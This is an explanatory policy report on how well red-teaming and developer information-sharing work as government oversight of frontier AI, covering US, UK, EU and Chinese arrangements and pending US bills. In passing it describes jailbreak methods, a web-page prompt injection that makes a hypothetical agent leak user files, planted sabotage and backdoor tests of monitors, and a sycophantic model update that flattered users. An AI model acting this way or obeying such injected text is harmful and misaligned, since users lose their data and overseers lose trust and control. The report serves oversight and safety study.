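# How Well Red-Teaming and Information-Sharing Work as Government Oversight of Frontier AI

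## What the two tools are and why governments want them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a medical paper or operate a computer on someone's behalf, whereas most older AI systems did only one job. Few companies build frontier models because few can afford to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

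Governments rely mainly on two tools to oversee frontier AI models. In red-teaming, they attack the models in controlled tests or have someone else do it. In information-sharing, they get developers to tell them things the public does not know. Both are attempts to deal with the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do.

### What the developer knows and the government does not

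A developer knows what data went into its model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on the company's own tests. Much of this never leaves the company. Companies keep some of it secret for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding information that attackers could use, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that secrecy can also hide things like the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot afford to rebuild the model to check. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any they sell, so a government that studied only public products would see only the weaker models.

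Those in-house models are the hardest part of the problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, academics test it and rivals take it apart. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. Such a model may also run with fewer protections. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast in-house models with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, whose makers must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

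Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Reporting can therefore help a government only with information that companies already have on file. Someone has to test the model to find out the rest.

The worst case people worry about is described in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In it, a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without officials even knowing it existed. Governments also have a more routine need to understand the AI they buy, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules work better when the people writing them understand what developers actually do.

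Three government bodies come up repeatedly in this field. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national-security risks. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models to inform government. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and is the only regulator of the three.

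### Red-teaming and the things people confuse it with

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as an adversary to find a system's harmful capabilities or ways its protections fail. In a typical exercise, the testers learn what the model is supposed to refuse, then try one approach after another until it complies. A trick that gets past the refusals is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are very simple. For example, researchers have got harmful answers out of models by putting the request in the past tense.

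Four other activities are closely related, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose a company is about to release a model called Halyard. It can hold conversations and also work as an agent, meaning that it runs programs, reads files and sends messages without a person approving each step. Halyard is very good at finding security flaws in software. Its developer has trained it to refuse to help people break into computer systems, but nobody yet knows how reliably it refuses.

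A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score at the end, is the cheapest test to run. Halyard solves 71% of a set of hacking exercises, an improvement on its predecessor's 52%. Such results are useful and repeatable, but the exercises may look little like a real company's network. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

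A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, sometimes using benchmarks. Here the evaluators take a version of Halyard with the refusals removed, give it good tools and plenty of time, and have it try to break into a mock corporate network, which it does. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and if the evaluators had put little effort into it, Halyard would have looked safer than it is. They now know that Halyard would be dangerous if malicious users could get at this ability, but not whether those users could, since the public will not have the version tested.

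A red team tests the public version of Halyard, with its refusals in place, by acting as people who would misuse it. Asking outright for an attack fails, but on the third day one tester splits the job into a dozen innocent-looking programming questions and combines the answers into a working attack. Another tester hides an instruction in a web page. Halyard reads the page while doing a task for a user and sends that user's private files to a stranger, while its replies stay polite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the distinction between harmful text and harmful actions central to testing agents. A red team that looked only for harmful text would miss the leaked files, which it would catch by checking Halyard's actions.

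After the release, the company opens a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they report. Thousands of people try, and one of them finds that the model refuses less reliably in a language that was rare in its training data. A bounty attracts more people, with more varied approaches, than any hired team can offer. But nobody is responsible for covering any particular risk, and participants normally have only the access that every customer has. CAISI's closest equivalent is the open competition, in which, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, participants compete to develop new attacks on models and their defences.

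Finally, an audit is an independent check, against stated criteria, of whether an evaluation or a report is sound and complete. An auditor doesn't need to attack Halyard. The auditor in our example reads the logs and finds two problems that the other four exercises would have missed: the capability evaluation used a version six weeks older than the one on sale, and someone marked the file leak as fixed without retesting it.

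In practice, people use the term "red-teaming" much less consistently than this. At a December 2024 workshop for people from academia, government and industry, held by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants mostly agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that no best practices for it existed. CSET found that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation, which would exclude a company's own team, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts company teams. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that when a program runs thousands of stock attacks on a model and reports the share that worked, the exercise looks a lot like a benchmark. A minister who hears that a company red-teamed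 its model would therefore still need to ask who attacked which version, with what access, and for how long.

### What developers can tell a government

Information-sharing means that developers give government non-public facts about models, risks and incidents, either on a schedule or in response to an event. Companies sometimes use the term more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves it for a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in which governments, companies and researchers all give and receive, as described in its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum treats incident reporting separately, as a formal one-way notice from a company to an authority within a set time after the event. It warns against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. An engineer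 who wants to warn a government counterpart about a new jailbreak, for example, would like to be sure that the call does not count as a legal notification.

Information-sharing, broadly defined, covers several different arrangements. One is scheduled reporting, in which companies report every quarter or every year, even when nothing has gone wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that reports on in-house models should cover their capabilities, what the company uses them for, their safety measures and how the company governs them. A government might learn from such a report that a stronger successor to Halyard is already writing the company's code. But in-house models change continuously and have no release date to set the timing of a report, so the description may be out of date within weeks.

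Incident reports come after an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or nearly did, and what gets reported depends heavily on how the rules define such an event. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. One of its ten practices is notifying the government. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions directed by the operator or an attacker do not count as uninstructed. If Halyard left its test environment unprompted, that would qualify, but sending out private files because of an instruction hidden in a web page would not. A government that collected only reports of control incidents would need another channel to learn about the theft.

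Companies can also disclose their test results. The amount of detail matters because a summary gives officials only the company's conclusion, while the underlying tasks, transcripts and scores would let them reach a different one. Kwon and Casper compared the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 and found that both require summaries of risk but not the evaluation data behind them.

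The most intrusive arrangement is access to staff and documents. *The Closing Window* treats mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with whistleblower protection, as the minimum. It also suggests interview programmes, third-party audits and permanent on-site inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Officials who meet staff in person can ask follow-up questions instead of relying on the company's wording in a written report.

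### Why neither tool does much alone

If government testers know only what the company has announced, they will attack the public Halyard because they have not heard of its successor. They will spend their first week rediscovering jailbreaks that the company's red team found in the spring, and they may never learn that one of the safeguards is new and barely tested. Red teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and whether the model can use its tools during the test. Most of those conditions depend on what the developer provides.

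The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that they would have no reason to ask about a model that exists only inside a company.

Reports need testing just as much. If Halyard's developer writes that the model's refusals hold, officials can only decide whether to believe it, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in either state's law. A red team that gets past the refusals in three days shows that the claim is wrong. The possibility of such a test ought to make companies more careful about what they write, but that is a guess about incentives, and no one has shown it for AI.

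### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Computer security had already adopted the idea. The National Security Agency was using red teams against classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to probe their defences. Hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker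 conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

The AI field thus inherited one term, "red-teaming", for two practices, breaking into a system and challenging the people who planned it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the field has kept only the first. Companies build a model, then look for prompts that make it misbehave, and call that red-teaming. The paper would keep this testing as the small "micro-level" part of a job covering seven stages, from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice the system slowly getting worse.

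In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported basic steps such as scanning the target or agreeing the terms of the exercise beforehand. Real attackers go for whatever is weakest, AI or not. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, but they acknowledge that many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix, whereas a small code change can often fix an ordinary software bug. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers tend to focus on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy.

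The criticism is now slightly out of date. Testers increasingly attack whole agents, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the standard software is being adapted to do the same. Microsoft's PyRIT can now score what an agent does with its tools as well as what it writes, and AISI's Inspect runs the agent inside a sealed-off environment. These changes address the complaint about testing models in isolation fairly well, but not the earlier questions of whether a company should have built the system or given it so much freedom.

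Governments have mostly chosen the narrow version, which makes some sense for them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the web page that sets out CAISSI's mission, says the centre should concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Outside testers can find out whether a model helps with those. But they don't attend the meeting where a company decides to let an in-house agent rewrite its own training code, and a government will hear about that meeting only if someone who was there reports it.

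## What it would mean for an oversight tool to be effective

An oversight tool is effective to the extent that frontier AI does less harm with the tool than it would have done without it. A testing body could examine twenty models a year, on time and within budget, and still be ineffective if its work changed nothing about the models or their release.

The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK Government's guidance on evaluating public policies, distinguishes process evaluations, which check whether officials are carrying out a policy as intended, from impact evaluations, which measure what changed and how far the policy caused it. Impact evaluations are rare in AI governance. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness, with some measuring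 only inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found limited evidence that risk management practices work, and described the newest laws as too recent to assess.

### From coverage to a lasting fix

Harm is hard to observe directly, so it helps to trace what has to happen before a single flaw is gone. One example is Halyard's file leak, which an attacker triggers with an instruction hidden in a web page.

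An oversight tool has to cover the model that has the flaw. Testers with access to the public Halyard but not to its in-house successor can do nothing about the same flaw in the successor. Someone then has to find the leak, and the developer has to fix it, perhaps by training Halyard to ignore instructions in web pages. The fix also has to work against similar attacks and survive later updates. Users are no safer if an attacker can hide the same instruction in an email attachment, or if the next update undoes the training.

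If a flaw has no known fix, someone has to limit the release by delaying Halyard, selling it only to vetted customers, or removing its ability to send files. Test results sometimes change the terms of a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

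But these are usually the developer's own decisions, and it can change its rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to companies' safety frameworks, describes a developer that had promised not to release any model in its "high" risk tier. A later version of the framework let the developer deploy such a model once mitigations had reduced the risk. The developer mentioned this in its change log. The new rule may be sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on whether the mitigations work, which someone also has to test.

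CSET points out that red-teaming measures security but does not improve it. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems.

Public health has a long-standing version of this chain. In 1978 T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization (WHO) objected to judging health services mainly by how many people could reach them, as *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* recounts. He proposed measuring several stages, from whether a service was available to whether people kept using it. Hardly anyone cited him for 30 years. In 2019 a group convened by the WHO and UNICEF recommended a six-step "cascade", which *A rapid systematic review and evidence synthesis of effective coverage measures* describes. It starts with people in need who contact a health service and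 ends with those who get the expected health outcome. *Recommendations for Using Health Service Coverage Cascades to Measure Effective Coverage* describes the method as useful for showing where a health system loses efficiency. A single summary figure works best when doctors can link the outcome directly to the treatment, and AI oversight is far from being able to link outcomes to its interventions that directly.

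### A worked example

All the figures here are fictional. Suppose that frontier models contain 100 serious flaws, spread evenly among them. A testing programme covers 90% of the models. Testers find 50% of the flaws in those models, developers fix 80% of what the testers find, and 70% of the fixes hold. The covered models then contain 90 flaws, of which testers find 45 and developers fix 36. About 25 stay fixed:

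0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.252

None of the four percentages looks terrible, yet three-quarters of the flaws survive. The table shows what happens when one percentage changes.

| Fictional scenario | Covered | Found | Fixed | Fix holds | Flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 25% |
| Full coverage | 100% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |
| Detection doubled | 90% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
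| Every fix holds | 90% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 36% |
| Poor coverage | 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 14% |

A law that forced every developer to take part would raise the result only from 25% to 28%. Doubling detection from 50% would double the result, but that would require finding every flaw, which nobody can do. Raising detection to just 60% would bring the result to 30%, slightly more than full participation would.

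A legal mandate matters much more where coverage is poor. If the voluntary programme reached only half of the models, it would remove 14% of flaws, and a mandate that achieved full coverage would double that to 28%. A mandate could also raise the other percentages by giving testers better access or obliging companies to fix what the testers found.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that flaws are spread evenly across models. Suppose that the uncovered 10% of models are powerful in-house systems that contain 40% of the flaws. The programme then reaches only 60% of all flaws and removes 17% of the total, so covering every model would help much more than the original calculation suggested. The percentages can also affect each other. Better testers will find subtler flaws, which may be harder to fix, so doubling the detection rate might not quite double the share of flaws removed.

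The calculation also leaves out limits on release. In the example, developers fail to fix nine of the flaws that testers find. If someone restricted the release in all nine cases, the programme would deal with 34 flaws instead of 25, which is a bigger gain than full coverage would bring.

### What the developer would have done anyway

Developers have their own red teams, so the programme can't be credited with all 25 fixes. If those teams would have found and fixed 15 of the flaws without help, the government's contribution is the other 10. The counterfactual is what would have happened without a policy. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators normally estimate it from a group or period that the policy did not affect, as the UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* explains.

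A tool's effect also depends on timing. If government testers find a flaw two months before the company would have, they add two months of safety. A developer that reports a flaw has already found it, so information-sharing helps only if the report leads to further action, such as officials pressing for a quicker fix or warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

A government with limited staff should focus its testing on flaws that the developer lacks the knowledge or incentive to look for. A testing team that mostly repeats the company's own work could report many flaws and still have almost no effect.

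Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how hard it is to establish what would have happened without evaluation, even with good data. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored. The agent's reliability rose clearly between March and August 2026, and complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. But the company had no comparable agent running without evaluation, so Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement.

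### Deterrence and public knowledge

Two possible benefits fall outside the chain. One is deterrence. A developer that expects a government test may fix more flaws beforehand, including in models the testers never examine. The chain therefore understates the value of a tool that deters well. If developers fixed every flaw in advance, testers would find nothing and the programme would appear useless.

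The other is public knowledge. If a government publishes what it learns, a hospital can decide not to buy Halyard, and researchers can look for the same flaw in other models, even if the developer does nothing. Publication can also help attackers, so the benefit depends on how much detail the government publishes and when.

Neither effect justifies assuming that an oversight tool works. When testers find little, an official can always claim that the tests are making developers behave well. To show deterrence, the official would need evidence that developers changed their behaviour before testing because they expected to be tested.

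### Which evidence counts for most

Expert opinion is the weakest evidence that a tool works. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on which measures would reduce risk. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. These are the things that go wrong in practice. Expert views are useful for choosing what to try, but Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

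Counts of findings are somewhat better because they show that testers found something real, but they don't show how many flaws the testers missed or whether anyone fixed the ones they found. A count can also rise because the model got worse or because the testers had more time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that even the percentage of attacks that succeed can be compared across systems only if the tests validly measure the same thing.

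A before-and-after comparison is at least a test for change, but many things change at once, including the measurement. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores levelled off, which hid the agent's progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks on safeguards have been succeeding less often, which is good news. But companies have been improving their defences for their own reasons, so the trend alone can't show how much government testing contributed.

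Predictions made before anyone sees the results are harder to fudge. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers publicly registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but filed the revision before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also corrected an error that had favoured their own method. A study like this can show whether a pre-release test accurately predicts what happens after release, but not whether anyone acts on the test's findings.

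Experiments give the strongest evidence because the researcher controls what differs between the groups. A government could choose at random which models its testers examine first, then compare how many flaws outsiders later find in each group, but with so few frontier developers, the sample would be tiny. It is more practical to plant failures and count how many the overseers catch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors inside a sealed copy of a company's research environment. Since the experimenters know how many attempts the system made, they can calculate a detection rate, which a count of findings alone cannot provide. The paper cautions that this does not quite measure how much oversight a company achieves in its real work, where nobody knows how many failures exist.

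### Why catastrophes leave so little data

Governments worry most about very rare harms, which makes it nearly impossible to judge an oversight tool by outcomes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a tool cuts it to 1%. The tool would be extremely valuable, but the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the tool had worked.

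It could even do damage. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch.

Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as detection rates, near misses and whether fixes last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also accepts historical case comparisons, modelling and simulation as evidence for policy. Using any of this evidence requires assuming that the flaws people can measure resemble the ones that would cause a disaster.

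People disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In one article, seventeen researchers call for a high standard of evidence about risks before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that companies disclose selectively, so a government that waits for proof before it requires transparency may never get the proof. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The two sides disagree less about red-teaming and incident reporting than about most policies, because the seventeen researchers support both, although they don't specify a role for regulators. Both tools produce evidence as they run, so it seems reasonable to start them on modest evidence and require much more before judging them effective.

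### Three hard cases

Suppose that government testers spend three weeks on Halyard and find nothing. They have removed no flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. The test may still have been worth running if a bad result would have led someone to delay the release. But a clean result isn't a success in itself, and it does harm if the testers missed a flaw and their report persuades a hospital to trust Halyard. If effectiveness were measured by the number of completed tests, even that harmful test would count as a success.

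Zhang and Esposito prove that if an evaluation's results can't change which repairs are made, the evaluation has no value and running it is a net loss equal to its cost. In their model, one firm does both the testing and the repairing. When a government does the testing, a finding can have value even if the developer ignores it, provided that a customer or another company acts on it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case inside the company. Before an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because automated evaluations and trials with users looked good. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The testers' warning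 did not affect that release, but it had an effect later, when the company added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches based on such warnings.

Zhang and Esposito's model also suggests checking whether findings pile up while they wait for engineers. If they do, the shortage is in repair capacity, and hiring more testers will achieve little. If engineers are keeping up, better testing is the more useful investment.

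The last case is a report that is accurate but late. For example, Halyard's developer might give an in-house successor model permission to change the company's code, and officials might learn of it ten weeks later in a quarterly report. They would have lost the chance to object before the model started work, but they could still use the report if the company had not yet decided on a public release.

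Some reports will also be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the job-interview agent's current reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they saw from any software release. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few sudden shifts, and frontier models may change faster or slower. A government that wants quarterly reports would need to know which decisions developers make between reports.

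## What governments can require, and what developers do voluntarily

Government testers need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before release, and the law determines whether the developer can refuse. Halyard can illustrate the four basic arrangements.

Under a self-testing duty, Halyard's developer must red-team the model and keep records, but it picks the testers and judges the results. Under an access duty, the developer must also let in testers it does not control, either officials or an independent firm. Under a release gate, Halyard can't go on sale until it passes the required tests. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides whether outsiders test Halyard, and it can decide differently for the next model.

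People often confuse access duties with release gates because "mandatory pre-release testing" could mean either. A law that creates only an access duty might require a developer to give the government a month to test its model, but allow the developer to release it the next day whatever the testers found.

The EU requires developers to test their own models and can demand access to the models when it has a reason to. The United States and Britain rely on voluntary schemes at the national level. China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

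### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

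Article 55 requires developers to test their own models, but it does not specify how many people must attack the model, for how long, or what result would be bad enough to keep it off the market.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to tell whether it is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

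EU law therefore requires developers to give access, but only when officials request it in a particular case. Developers don't have to submit every new frontier model to the AI Office before release. If the Office never requests access to Halyard, only the developer and whoever it hires will have tested the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. These are strong powers, but the Commission has to build a case to use them, probably about a model that people are already using. Under a release gate, the developer would have to wait for permission before releasing the model.

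The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation. It is too early to tell how much the threat of a fine improves testing, because the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

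The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still satisfy Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own teams. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

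The second exception could matter a lot. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues in its proposal *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for checking AI developers does not yet exist and will probably take time to develop. If so, a company could search honestly, find nobody suitable and release its model with no outside evaluation.

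### American testing by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI has no power to block a model's release, even if the tests go badly.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts CAISI's pre-deployment evaluations among the existing building blocks of a federal safety system. It also argues that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the present arrangements favourably, but this argument is a good one, because a company's red team can't check whether a model's answer about a weapon matches something in a classified file.

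OpenAI used to want much stronger regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the company openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Since then, the federal government has become more worried about overregulation and has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, added a second voluntary scheme, focused on hacking. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary programme for developers whose models score highly on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which also conducts its own cyber operations, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

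If Halyard's developer took part, it would first ask the government whether Halyard qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. These partners would get Halyard early, partly so they could use it to secure critical infrastructure such as power grids. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed the government 90 days.

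The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. According to Wilson Sonsini, it does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for the government to respond. Developers will see their results only "as appropriate" and will have little opportunity to challenge a designation.

That secrecy makes some sense, since a public hacking benchmark would reveal to both developers and attackers what the NSA worries about. But it limits what the scheme can achieve, because a developer that learns only that Halyard is "covered" doesn't know what to fix. The definition also leaves out dangers other than hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not be covered, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it.

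### Britain's access without legal power

Britain's AISI has no statutory right to test any model. Developers give it access voluntarily, as they do with CAISI. AISI therefore has to give them a reason to cooperate, such as finding flaws that their own testers miss.

Relying on voluntary access has some advantages. AISI can start work on a new kind of risk without waiting for Parliament to define it, and companies can show AISI unreleased models that no statute covers. Engineers may also speak more freely to researchers who can't fine their employer. The Frontier Model Forum raised a similar concern, warning that information-sharing schemes could accidentally trigger legal duties.

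The obvious disadvantage is that the developer sets the terms. It can offer ten days instead of thirty, or the public version of Halyard instead of the one without refusals. AISI can complain or decline to take part, but it can't require better terms.

### Whether "voluntary" still means voluntary in America

A government that buys software and controls exports can pressure a developer without passing a law that requires testing. The developer might join a voluntary review because it fears losing federal contracts or permission to sell abroad.

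Wilson Sonsini identifies several ways the US government could impose requirements on AI developers. Executive Order 14409 tells CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to issue binding directives to other federal agencies. Agencies often write such directives into their contracts, so new security obligations could reach any AI company that sells to the government. A model that the NSA has designated for its hacking ability would also be a strong candidate for export controls, and the order's promise not to require licences for development and release does not mention exports. The president can also demand information from companies about capabilities that matter to national security, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act.

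The review could become compulsory in any of these ways. Good evidence that it has would be a federal contract that required participation, or an export licence that officials refused because a company had stayed out, but Wilson Sonsini reports neither. The order does not say how the government might obtain a model whose developer declines to take part.

Joining the review may also be riskier for a company than staying out. If Halyard's developer volunteers the model and the NSA designates it, the developer may have helped identify a product whose export the government will later restrict. Export controls could discourage companies from joining, particularly those that earn much of their money abroad. For now, the American scheme is best described as voluntary, with some pressure to take part that is hard to measure.

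### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this voluntary system with legal duties. As of 6 December 2026, none of their proposals is law, and some are not yet formal bills.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would rely on private testers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and supervise the testers, called "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The government could issue emergency orders, subject to court review, and each violation could cost a company up to $10 million a day. A revised version followed in November, so some of these details from the July text may have changed.

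Some duties would start only some time after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and the licensing system for IVOs. IVOs would then have to form and obtain licenses before a developer could hire a licensed one.

The bill's safety standard may be its hardest part to apply. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill text, treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Halyard would bring $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. Halyard passes easily if the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, but fails if the chance is one in a hundred, which makes it $500 billion. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so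 two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party reviews. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. This is one commentator's reading of a draft, but a federal law could reduce the government's power as well as increase it.

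The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and outsiders would check the companies' work. The government would get "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stronger laws.

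An emergency power is narrower than a requirement to clear models before release. Officials would need some reason to think Halyard was dangerous before they could stop it, and they might not have one unless somebody had already tested it well.

A simpler House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The reports would give officials information, but the requirement would not by itself give them anyone to test the models. The quality of that information would also depend on how well developers had looked for those capabilities.

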